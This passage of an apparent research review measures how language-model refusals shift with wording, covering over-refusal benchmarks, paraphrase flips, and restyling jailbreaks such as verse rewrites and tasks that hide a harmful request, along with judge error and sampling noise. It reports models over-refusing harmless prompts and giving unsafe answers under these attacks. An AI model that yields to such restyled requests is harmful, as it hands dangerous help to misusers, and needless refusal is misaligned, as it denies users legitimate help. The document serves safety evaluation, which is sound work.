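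Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *When Safety Blocks Sense*, studied the same problem on a larger scale. They generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from over-refusal benchmarks, leaving 10,724 prompts after filtering. For each prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered. They scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and these neighbours, using three signals: the model's internal representation of the words, the probability it gave to each word, and how predictable it found the prompt as a whole. Their "confusion rate" is the share of refusals with a score of at least 0.75.

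Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, refused 499 and 500 of the prompts, so both had an over-refusal rate of about 4.7%. But their confusion rates were 40.9% and 0.4%, or roughly 204 of Mistral's refusals and 2 of Qwen's.

Mistral's 41% confusion rate is not the share of its refusals that flip under paraphrase. The two models' average scores were fairly close, at 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, and most scores for each model lay within about 0.04 of its average. The cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average and far above Qwen's, so a modest difference in scores becomes an enormous difference in confusion rates. The neighbours could also come from anywhere in the collection, so they weren't always paraphrases of the refused prompt. The researchers identified refusals by phrase matching, which introduces some errors.

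The data support the weaker conclusion that models with the same refusal rate can differ in how they treat prompts close to the ones they refuse. The XSTest figures are better evidence of how often flips occur, though they come from a much smaller set of prompts.

These figures may also overstate the problem in the latest models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) first describes a test of six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks, sent one at a time. It reports that the classic over-refusal benchmarks are now close to saturated, so current models answer nearly all of their harmless prompts. If these models also answer nearly all paraphrases of those prompts, researchers will need harder prompts to measure flips.

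### Older and newer models

Researchers had shown that phrasing affects refusals well before these experiments. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe requests written as instructions, ten for each of 44 topics, and 20 variations of each request. Some variations go well beyond paraphrase, using persuasion or encoded text, but others resemble ordinary differences in how people write. The table shows how these changed the share of requests that eight models of the time fulfilled, a measure close to the unsafe-answer rate.

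| Variation | Change across the eight models, in points |
|---|---|
| Phrased as a question | −13 to +2 |
| Misspellings | −2 to +12 |
| Slang | −11 to +12 |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 |
| French translation | −1 to +8 |
| Chinese translation | −3 to +15 |

Technical terms raised the figure in every model, but most of the other variations had small or mixed effects, much as Zhou and colleagues later found. Both studies tested GPT-4o, whose rate rose by 2 points in Chinese in the earlier study and by 0.8 points in the later one. Xie and colleagues reported these results as averages for each variation, which can't show how many individual requests flipped in each direction.

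*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) mainly studied whether models can predict their own refusals, but it also measured consistency directly in somewhat newer models. It tested 300 requests, ranging from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, in their original wording and two paraphrases. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same decision on all three wordings for 87% to 89% of requests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. GPT-5.2 refused the remaining 75 requests in some wordings and answered them in others.

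Those percentages can't be attributed entirely to paraphrase, because Gondil didn't separately measure how much results vary when the wording stays the same. If a model refused a request half the time at random, three runs of identical wording would give a mixed result 75% of the time. Gondil also counted partial refusals as refusals, and many Claude and GPT answers decline one part of a request and help with another. A small change in such an answer could change how it was classified. Still, the newer models were clearly not immune to paraphrase, and the figures are in the same range as the 15% to 39% that Zhou and colleagues found using five wordings that varied more.

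Average refusal rates can also change with wording. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 1.9% of 647 harmful requests when they were worded bluntly and 52.6% when they were worded indirectly. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries. Indirect questions had a small, often protective effect in the earlier experiment, and the counting method alone can't easily explain the difference. The models, requests and rewordings also differed, so the finding that averages barely move is best treated as applying to plain paraphrase and the rewordings Zhou and colleagues used.

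Translation has a modest average effect in recent models too. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scored 14 models from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (refusal) on prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. For most models, the average score across all four languages was within 0.04 of the English score. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four languages, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three.

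Two of the newest models in that test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 in every language. Naphade attributes this entirely to the companies' moderation filters, which blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so the scores don't measure how consistently the models themselves refuse. Sending reworded requests through such a service tests the filter first, and tests the model only when the filter lets a prompt through.

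The developer's instructions to the model can matter as much as the user's phrasing. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) changed only those instructions and kept 36 biology requests the same. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points in two Claude models and by 27 to 87 points in three models from other companies.

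## How much do refusals change when the style changes sharply?

Restyling a request changes average results far more than plain paraphrase does. The main measurements come from Icaro Lab, a group at the company DEXAI that works with Sapienza University of Rome. In its two largest tests, the unsafe-answer rate rose by 35 and 51 percentage points. But the rate barely changed for some models, and the test with the 51-point rise changed more than the style.

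### The same requests in verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, started with 1,200 AILuminate prompts. They used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to turn each prompt into verse in a single pass, with standing instructions to keep the intent and hazard category and not to make the request more harmful. They then gave both versions to 25 models from nine developers. Each poem is paired with a plain prompt that should be the same request, and the same judges labelled both sets of answers.

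The researchers sent each prompt once, as a single message, and kept the developers' default safety settings. Three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) labelled the roughly 60,000 answers as safe or unsafe, and each answer received the majority label. Refusals counted as safe. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the unsafe-answer rates.

| Developer | Unsafe, original wording | Unsafe, verse | Unsafe share multiplied by | Safe share divided by |
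|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Mistral AI | 21.89% | 70.65% | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen | 6.32% | 62.20% | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.05% | 52.20% | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| All 25 models | 8.08% | 43.07% | 5.3 | 1.6 |

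The rise occurred in every hazard category, from 25 points for sexual content to 45 for privacy. It varied much more between developers, from 3 points for Anthropic to 62 for DeepSeek. Bisconti and colleagues found that a model's developer predicted its result better than the model's size or capability did.

The rates of unsafe answers on the plain prompts did little to predict the rates in verse. Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 mini had similar rates on the plain prompts, at 2.9% and 2.2%, but their rates in verse were 55.4% and 3.7%.

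Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only one of the 25 models to become safer. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, or from about 27 answers to 7, so the effect is not quite universal, despite the paper's title. The other 24 models gave more unsafe answers, although GPT-5 nano's rise, from about 10 to 18, is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Models gave unsafe answers to these poems 62% of the time, with rates ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the paper reports no results for the same 20 requests in prose, so it is unclear how much the verse contributed to the 62%. Many models might have answered these requests anyway.

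### Restyling with an added task

In April 2026, the same lab published the larger benchmark by Galisai and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the restyled prompts in five styles, each with an added analytical task. The benchmark has 7,047 items. Across 31 models, the unsafe-answer rate was 3.84% for the original wordings and 55.14% for the restyled ones, with the five styles ranging from 36.8% to 64.7%. (The paper elsewhere gives an overall rate of 55.75%, which is why it puts the gap at 51.3 points in one place and 51.9 in another.)

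Each model was probably tested on only a fraction of the benchmark. A model's percentages for single hazards change in steps of about 2 points, which suggests at most 50 or so restyled prompts per hazard and around 700 in all. That is enough to estimate a model's overall rate to within about 4 points, but comparisons between hazards within one model are unreliable.

The spread between models was again very wide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unsafe answers to 9.2% of the restyled prompts and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 81.0%. Anthropic had the lowest average of any developer, at 16.7%. OpenAI's was about 42%, but its two open-weight models raised that average. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini had rates of 30.2% and 22.5%.

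Five models appear under the same name in both tests:

| Model | Original wording, 2025 | Verse, 2025 | Restyled with an added task, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.8% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9% | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, which had become safer in verse, gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the 2026 prompts. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), from the same lab, tested 26 models with a different restyling. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest unsafe-answer rate, at 33%. Anthropic's models averaged 47.5%, and OpenAI's ranged from 35% to 57%. So a model that gives few unsafe answers in one unfamiliar style may give many more in another.

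The 2026 benchmark changes the style of its prompts and also adds a task. It has no version with the task in plain wording, or with the style and no task, so nobody can tell how much of the 51-point difference is due to style. Galisai and colleagues added the task deliberately, to set the model's helpfulness against its safety training, and they describe the benchmark as a test of both unusual style and concealed goals. They argue that people who misuse models in practice may well hide their aims inside interpretation or translation work, which is a fair reason to run such a test. The verse study is the better guide to the effect of rephrasing alone, with some reservations about its rewrites, discussed below.

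### Did refusals fall tenfold?

Bisconti and colleagues' tables don't support their conclusion, in a passage on EU compliance testing, that a minimal change of style can reduce refusal rates "by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold.

The tables list safe and unsafe answers without counting refusals separately, so the share of safe answers is the closest available measure. That share fell from 91.9% to 56.9%, a factor of 1.6. DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 had the largest fall of any model on the 1,200 prompts, from 91.2% to 23.3%, a factor of 3.9.

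The unsafe-answer rate rose more than fivefold overall and almost nineteenfold for Qwen3-Max, which is evidently where the abstract's "up to 18 times" comes from. These multiples depend heavily on the starting rate. GPT-OSS-120B's unsafe-answer rate rose elevenfold, but only from 0.8% to 8.9%, and the model still answered safely 91% of the time.

Refusals may have fallen further than safe answers did, since some models may have responded to a poem with harmless help. But for the overall refusal rate to have dropped tenfold, at least 48% of all answers to the verse would have had to be harmless without being refusals. Nothing in the paper suggests that so many were. Four models each answered at most one of the 20 hand-written poems safely, and the authors may have had these in mind, but the fall can't be calculated without prose results.

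The 2026 benchmark shows the same pattern, with unsafe answers rising by a factor of 14 while safe answers fell by a factor of 2.1, from 96.2% to 44.9%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the worst performer, still gave safe answers to 19% of the restyled prompts, so its safe share fell by at most a factor of about five.

Refusals can fall more than tenfold when the style changes sharply. *Adversarial Reframing* (2026) reports that rewriting prompts cut the refusal rate of GPT-4o, an older model, from 37–60% to under 1% on several benchmarks. Refusal rates don't show how many of the new answers were harmful.

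When prompts were written in verse, models gave about five times as many unsafe answers and about 40% fewer safe ones. Both figures reflect the same 35-percentage-point change.

### AILuminate under known adversarial rewrites

In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) applied publicly known adversarial rewrites to the 1,200 demonstration prompts and tested 39 open-weight models on text. The share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. Every model did worse under the rewrites, and 35 of the 39 dropped by at least one grade.

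Bisconti and colleagues say that verse had a larger effect than these specialised techniques. The rate of unsafe answers did rise more with verse, by 35.0 percentage points against 19.8 in the MLCommons test. (One passage of their paper puts the MLCommons rise at roughly 10% to 20%, but their table gives the correct figures, 20.11% to 39.93%.) The final rates were closer, at 43% for verse and 40% for MLCommons. Most of the difference comes from the starting rates, and the two tests used different models and judges. The verse study included closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which rarely fail on plain prompts, while MLCommons tested only models with open weights.

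The MLCommons figure is also an average over many tactics, and Goel and colleagues point out that the ones that hardly worked make the overall effect smaller. Comparing verse with that average shows that a fixed, automatic change of style, not tailored to any model, can weaken safety by a similar amount, but not that verse is stronger than the best-known techniques.

A year later, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reported rather different results. It tested eight open-weight models on 264 AILuminate prompts, first in the original wording and then rewritten in 11 known ways.

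| Test | Models | Unsafe, original wording | Unsafe, rewritten | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.5, October 2025 | 39 | 20.1% | 39.9% | 19.8 |
| Icaro Lab, verse, November 2025 | 25 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 35.0 |
| Icaro Lab, added task, April 2026 | 31 | 3.8% | 55.1% | 51.3 |
| MLCommons v1.0, October 2026 | 8 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 7.6 |

The models, prompts, rewrites and judges all changed between the two MLCommons releases, so, as Maple and colleagues warn, the drop from 19.8 to 7.6 points isn't evidence that models have improved. The three smaller models in the new test got worse by about 21 points on average, about as much as the 2025 models did. That implies an average change of about zero for the five larger ones.

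Three of those larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, became safer under the rewrites. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the rewrites as attacks or failed to understand them, or that the judge may have failed to understand the answers, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Gemma 4 31B was also in the Icaro Lab benchmark six months earlier, where it gave unsafe answers to 68.4% of the restyled prompts. GPT-OSS-120B got only 3.3 points worse in the MLCommons test, but it gave unsafe answers to 55.6% of the restyled prompts in the Icaro Lab benchmark. The two tests therefore give nearly opposite impressions of the same models, even though both start from AILuminate prompts. Perhaps developers have trained their models against the published techniques that MLCommons uses, and that training doesn't extend to unfamiliar styles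 and tasks. The judges may also account for part of the gap.

On a set of answers that people had labelled, the MLCommons judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Its error rates must have been lower in the benchmark itself. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers, and a larger share of unsafe ones, would report an unsafe-answer rate of at least 37.9%, but the rate under the rewrites was 18.65%. The labelled set probably contained more borderline answers, and plain refusals are easy to judge. Maple and colleagues say that readers shouldn't take the absolute rates as precise.

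With the original wording, the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 1.6% for violent crime to 20.3% for sexual content. With the rewritten prompts, the rate was between 14.8% and 22.7% in every category, and violent crime had the largest rise. The researchers chose the prompts for their suitability, so these rates are not representative of each hazard, but the very low rate for violent crime clearly depended on plain wording.

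### Judges, meaning and filters

The linguist João Queiroz was an early critic of the verse study. Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, accepts that the effect looks robust but objects that language models both wrote the poems and judged the answers, which risks circularity. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, so each helped judge its own answers, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, was also used to write the poems. The 2026 benchmark has the same overlap. MLCommons, by contrast, had a rule against testing any model that helped to write or judge the prompts, and disclosed one case where it broke the rule by mistake.

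Bisconti and colleagues checked the judges against human labels. Five people supplied 2,100 labels for 600 of the answers, and the paper reports strong agreement with the judges but gives no figure. It also describes the sample in one place as 5% of all answers, when 600 is about 1%. Self-grading seems unlikely to explain much of the 35-point rise, since most of the 25 models had no part in the judging.

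The labelling rules matter more. In the verse study, an answer could count as unsafe if the model went along willingly with a harmful request, even without giving usable instructions, which is a broader standard than "usable harmful content". Bisconti and colleagues say that their judging was conservative and that the true rates are probably higher. They note that their judges rated 8% of answers to the original prompts unsafe, against 20% for MLCommons. The models differed too, so this is weak evidence of how strict the judges were.

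Under the published instructions for the 2026 benchmark, judges saw the answer without the request and had to choose "unsafe" whenever they were uncertain. This rule applied to both kinds of prompt but probably didn't affect them equally, because a long literary analysis leaves much more room for doubt than a short refusal. The rule would therefore tend to widen the gap, though by how much is unknown. Galisai and colleagues report a human check only of the cases that the judges couldn't settle.

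Neither study provides much evidence that the rewrites kept their meaning. The verse study checked that each poem still belonged to the same hazard category, and discarded fewer than 1% of them. But a poem can stay in the violent crime category and still make a vaguer or different request. Some of Zhou and colleagues' much plainer rewordings failed a direct check of intent, and verse would probably do no better. Bisconti and colleagues concede that some drift in meaning is inherent in verse. This drift could lower the measured rate of unsafe answers, because a vaguer request is easier to answer harmlessly, or raise it, because a judge may count cheerful engagement with the request as unsafe.

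The lack of repeat runs is less of a problem for the averages, because with 1,200 prompts per model, chance alone can't produce a rise of 30 or 60 points. But without repeat runs, nobody can tell which individual requests got a different response because of the style and which would have got one on a second attempt with the same wording.

Both studies also tested the models with the developers' default settings. Bisconti and colleagues say they didn't test stricter settings or the extra filters that companies often place around a model, and that these could weaken or strengthen the effect. Filters can make a large difference, as the AIR-BENCH Live results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed. The Icaro Lab figures are best read as describing models with default protections, and a finished product may do better or worse.

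### Replication and newer models

Queiroz noted in December 2025 that the verse study still lacked independent replication, and that its authors had withheld the poems for safety reasons, which makes replication harder. The closest rerun since then, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), is from the same lab. It repeated the comparison on one smaller open model, Qwen3-14B, and found nearly the same result, with unsafe answers rising from 10.44% to 46.92%. This time people checked all the labels, which answers part of the criticism of the judges.

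The rerun also raises doubts about whether the lab tested only style. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts, and the rewriting instruction asked for more than a change of form. Sorokoletova and colleagues also hand-labelled the answers to a separate set of 20 matched pairs, and found seven unsafe answers in verse and six in prose. Twenty pairs on one model can't overturn a result from 1,200, but they show why it matters that the prose results for the original 20 hand-written poems are missing.

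Neither of the two large Icaro Lab tests covers a model released after the spring of 2026. For newer models, the nearest evidence comes from a test of determined attacks rather than restyled prompts. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI ran, and it found no general method of breaking either model for less than about $14,000. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, less than $300 was enough. The developers rank in much the same order as in the verse study, where Anthropic and OpenAI also did far better than xAI and Google.

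## How much of the change is measurement noise?

A refusal rate can change even when the wording stays the same. The model may answer differently on a second run, the servers may process the request in a different batch, or the judge may mislabel an answer. This noise is large enough to explain the small changes in average refusal rates when requests are plainly paraphrased, but far too small to explain the 35-point rise in unsafe answers when they are rewritten as verse. It is harder to tell whether noise explains why an individual request flips between refusal and compliance, because for most models nobody has measured the noise.

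### Running the same prompt again

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next word. At higher temperatures it picks partly at random, so its answer to the same prompt may open with an apology on one run and with advice on the next. The rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model's refusal changes when the same request is repeated. Larsen first published the study in December 2025 and revised its figures in October 2026. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each received 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each request was run 20 times per model, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Over all 20 runs, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label, depending on the model. The table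 shows the share that got more than one label within five runs at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Much of this instability comes from the middle label, partial help. On average, 24.9% of requests changed label over the 20 runs. That falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Inconsistent judging also caused some of the changes. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers in all five runs at temperature zero, but the judge gave mixed labels for 9 of those requests.

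Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed, and 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of those about self-harm. The exact shares are doubtful because the copyright, hacking and misinformation groups alone would contain about 132 unstable requests, more than the study's highest overall count of 125.

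Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, saw no safe answer become unsafe when they repeated prompts at temperature zero. They used commercially hosted models, their harm categories didn't include copyright, and they counted only changes from safe to unsafe. Any of these could explain the different result, so a noise level measured on one set of models and prompts may not apply to another.

Random flips matter much less for averages because they largely cancel out. Suppose a fifth of 1,200 requests (240) were coin tosses and the rest always got the same label. The measured rate would have a standard deviation of √(240 × 0.25) ÷ 1,200, or about 0.65 percentage points, and two runs would differ by less than 2 points about 95% of the time. The real variation is probably smaller, because most unstable requests get one label far more often than the other.

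Noise builds up, however, when a test counts a request as failed after a single unsafe answer in many tries. If each try fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *K* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

If the chance of failure on each try (*p*) is 1%, the chance of at least one failure reaches about 60% after 90 tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 100 times each at temperature 0.8. The model had no failures with one answer per request, but with 100 answers, a judge that grades how specific and convincing an answer is found at least one failure for half the requests.

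That 50% may include a lot of judge error, since some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of answers would produce about the same rate through errors alone if it graded all 100 answers (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5). Judge errors also accumulate in any-wording failure rates, but much less over five tries.

### Estimating a failure probability

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. Each model received each prompt 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. The paper treated each run as an independent trial and estimated the probability of failure as the share of runs that failed.

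At temperature zero, Gemma failed in 19.5% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 7.8%. From these rates, Broadwater predicts about 19,500 and 7,800 failures per 100,000 queries. The prediction holds only if all the queries resemble the test prompts, and ordinary traffic doesn't.

The definition of failure was also very broad. Of Gemma's 19.5 points, 14.1 came from answers that didn't refuse outright but gave no direct harmful instructions. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 7.8 points, 6.1 came from gibberish. Harmful answers accounted for 5.4 points for Gemma and 1.3 for GPT-OSS-20B.

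Broadwater argues that a conventional test hides these failures, because the two models scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 with three runs per prompt. On Broadwater's scoring scale, the labels from the 100 runs average about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B. The number of runs can't explain this gap, because three runs and 100 runs at the same temperature estimate the same average, only with different precision. Something else must have differed between the two tests. More runs do reveal more prompts that fail at least once, but they don't systematically raise the average failure rate.

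A higher temperature did not always raise the failure rate. The rate hardly changed for three of the models, and it fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B.

### Sharing a server

A busy AI service processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total. This usually doesn't change the output, but if two candidates for the next word are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks and occasionally turn a refusal into an answer. This can happen even at temperature zero.

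In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) sent the same prompts to three small models in batches of different sizes. Safety prompts were paired with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions to check whether batching affects refusals more than other answers. At first it seemed to, since 0.51% of labels changed on the safety prompts, compared with 0.14% on the ordinary questions.

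A reviewer then read 63 of the answers whose labels had changed and found that only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. In the rest, the scoring software had made errors, for example when a refusal was worded differently. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, almost the same as the uncorrected rate for capability. This figure is approximate because it relies on one person's reading.

A larger test with 15 models found no sign that batching affects safety labels more than capability labels. Between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. In total, 159 answers turned into refusals and 81 refusals turned into answers. Automatic pattern matching produced these labels too, so the true rates may well be lower.

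Kadadekar also confirmed in a smaller experiment that batching was the cause. Of 55 prompts whose labels had changed before, 22 changed again on standard serving software, and none changed on a version that gives the same result at any batch size. On this evidence, batching is a minor source of noise, but the study covers only small models at temperature zero, so large commercial services could behave differently.

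### When the judge reacts to style

Judges make far more errors than batching causes, but not every error can produce a false effect of wording. Let *u* be the true share of unsafe answers, *a* the share of unsafe answers that the judge misses, and *b* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

*m* = (1 − *a*)*u* + *b*(1 − *u*)

If *a* and *b* are the same for both wordings, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* at 10% and *b* at 5%, a real rise of 20 points would appear as 17. A judge whose errors are constant therefore tends to understate the effect of wording. A judge can create an apparent effect where none exists only if its errors change with the wording, for instance because poems draw more literary answers and the judge handles those differently.

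Some judges change their verdicts when an answer is rewritten in another style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. Human labels were almost the same for the rewritten answers as for the originals. When the answers became stories, the judge that comes with HarmBench missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. ShieldGemma and WildGuard also missed more, while Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged slightly more of the harmless answers. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four judges.

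At these error rates, the HarmBench judge would have reported 55 unsafe answers in the original style and 39 in the story style, a 16-point change caused entirely by the judge, since the content was the same. The sample was small, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but errors in this direction would make literary prompts look less dangerous than they are.

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the team behind the paraphrase experiment, tested judges more strictly. It left 600 answers unchanged and placed one of nine short fixed texts before or after them. The most effective text made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", whereas the model's verdicts on identical input varied only 0.5% of the time. Another text made Llama Guard 4 misjudge 12.3% of harmful answers, but all nine had little effect on Claude Haiku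 4.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

The largest effects came from texts that added a claim as well as a tone. Texts that changed only the tone flipped about 2% of verdicts in the two weakest judges. Simpler grading instructions that told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing cut the 19.9% to 1.7%, so part of the problem is how researchers instruct a judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It compares four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers that small and medium-sized open models gave under attack, and concludes that the judges did little better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as unsafe. This left out the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise and make up most answers in many tests. The result therefore applies to flagged answers and is weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on a whole benchmark.

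One finding that applies to the restyling experiments is that its judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were still wrong. Bisconti and colleagues used a majority vote among three judges, which removes errors that the judges make independently but not errors that they share.

Language seems to be less of a problem for a good judge, since the judge's agreement with people in the paraphrase experiment was only a little lower for Chinese answers than for English ones.

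### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording is an artefact of crude scoring. They gave seven models questions from six general benchmarks, using 12 differently worded templates. Traditional scoring often looks for an answer in a fixed format, or compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. It can mark a correct answer wrong because of unexpected phrasing.

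On a set of science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of models also became much more stable.

Hua and colleagues studied right and wrong answers, not refusals, but the same thing can happen with refusals. Nguyen and colleagues tested harmful requests translated into languages with little training data. The attack success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by the judge that grades content. Many answers contained neither a refusal phrase nor any help. In one model, 31 of 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. Nobody had checked the content judge against human judgments in this setting, but a 93-point gap leaves little doubt that phrase matching was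 badly wrong.

The argument applies only partly to harmful requests, for two reasons. First, crude scoring can also hide an effect. When Zhou and colleagues tested their rewordings, phrase matching labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe, while their language-model judge labelled 4% to 20% unsafe, depending on the model and wording. Second, a judge scoring science questions is given the correct answer, whereas a judge scoring harmful requests has to decide how much help is too much, so replacing phrase matching with a language model removes less of the error than it does for science questions.

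Hua and colleagues' human labels also show a limit to their argument. People gave the same verdict under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, so for the other 27% the model was right in some wordings and wrong in others. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 48%. Better scoring made the averages stable, but many individual answers still changed, as refusals did under ordinary rewording.

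### Which effects are larger than the noise?

If judging error explained the whole verse result, the true rate of unsafe answers to the verse prompts would be about 8%, not the 43% the judges reported, and at least four in five of their "unsafe" labels on those answers would be wrong. Judges may do that badly on some attacks, so the best evidence is the rerun on Qwen3-14B, in which people checked all the labels and unsafe answers still rose by 36 points. Galisai and colleagues measured a 51-point rise, and 93% of the "unsafe" labels would have to be wrong for judging error to explain it. That is hard to believe, although their judges were told to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, which makes the exact size of the rise less certain.

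The effects of ordinary rewording are closer to the noise:

| Effect of rewording | Size | Noise for comparison | Larger than the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate, plain paraphrase | At most 2.4 points | Up to about 2.5 points between two runs, if 12% of 370 requests were coin tosses | No clear sign |
| Requests turning from safe to unsafe, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 | 9.2% and 6.2% | None of 370 in repeat runs | Yes, at temperature zero |
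| The same in GPT-4o and the two Gemini models | 5.4% to 13.0% | No repeat runs | Likely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, unclear for the others |
| Requests refused in only some of five wordings | 15% to 39% | Repeat runs reported only for unsafe answers | Probably in part |
| Mixed decisions over three wordings, GPT-5.2 | 25% | 13% to 24% in Larsen's models at temperature 1.0 | Impossible to tell |

The repeat runs for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 can't rule out judge errors that occur only with a particular wording or language, though the human labels suggest such errors were few.

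Small improvements deserve the same caution as small failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared safer in verse, with about 7 unsafe answers instead of 27. If the judges had missed 20 harmful answers among the 1,200 because of their literary style, there would have been no improvement.

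## Why does a refusal depend on wording?

Models learn to refuse from examples, and they can learn the wording of those examples as well as the harm in them. Researchers have offered three main explanations for why refusals vary with wording. Safety training may cover too few styles and languages, models may detect harm without refusing, and benchmark prompts may contain unusually explicit language that makes refusal easy. Each explanation has some support, and all three can be true at once.

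### Learning from examples

A developer first trains a model on an enormous range of text, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. To teach refusal, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals. Harmless requests paired with helpful answers go into the mix so that the model doesn't refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training minimises as

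*L* = *α* × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − *α*) × (loss on harmless requests)

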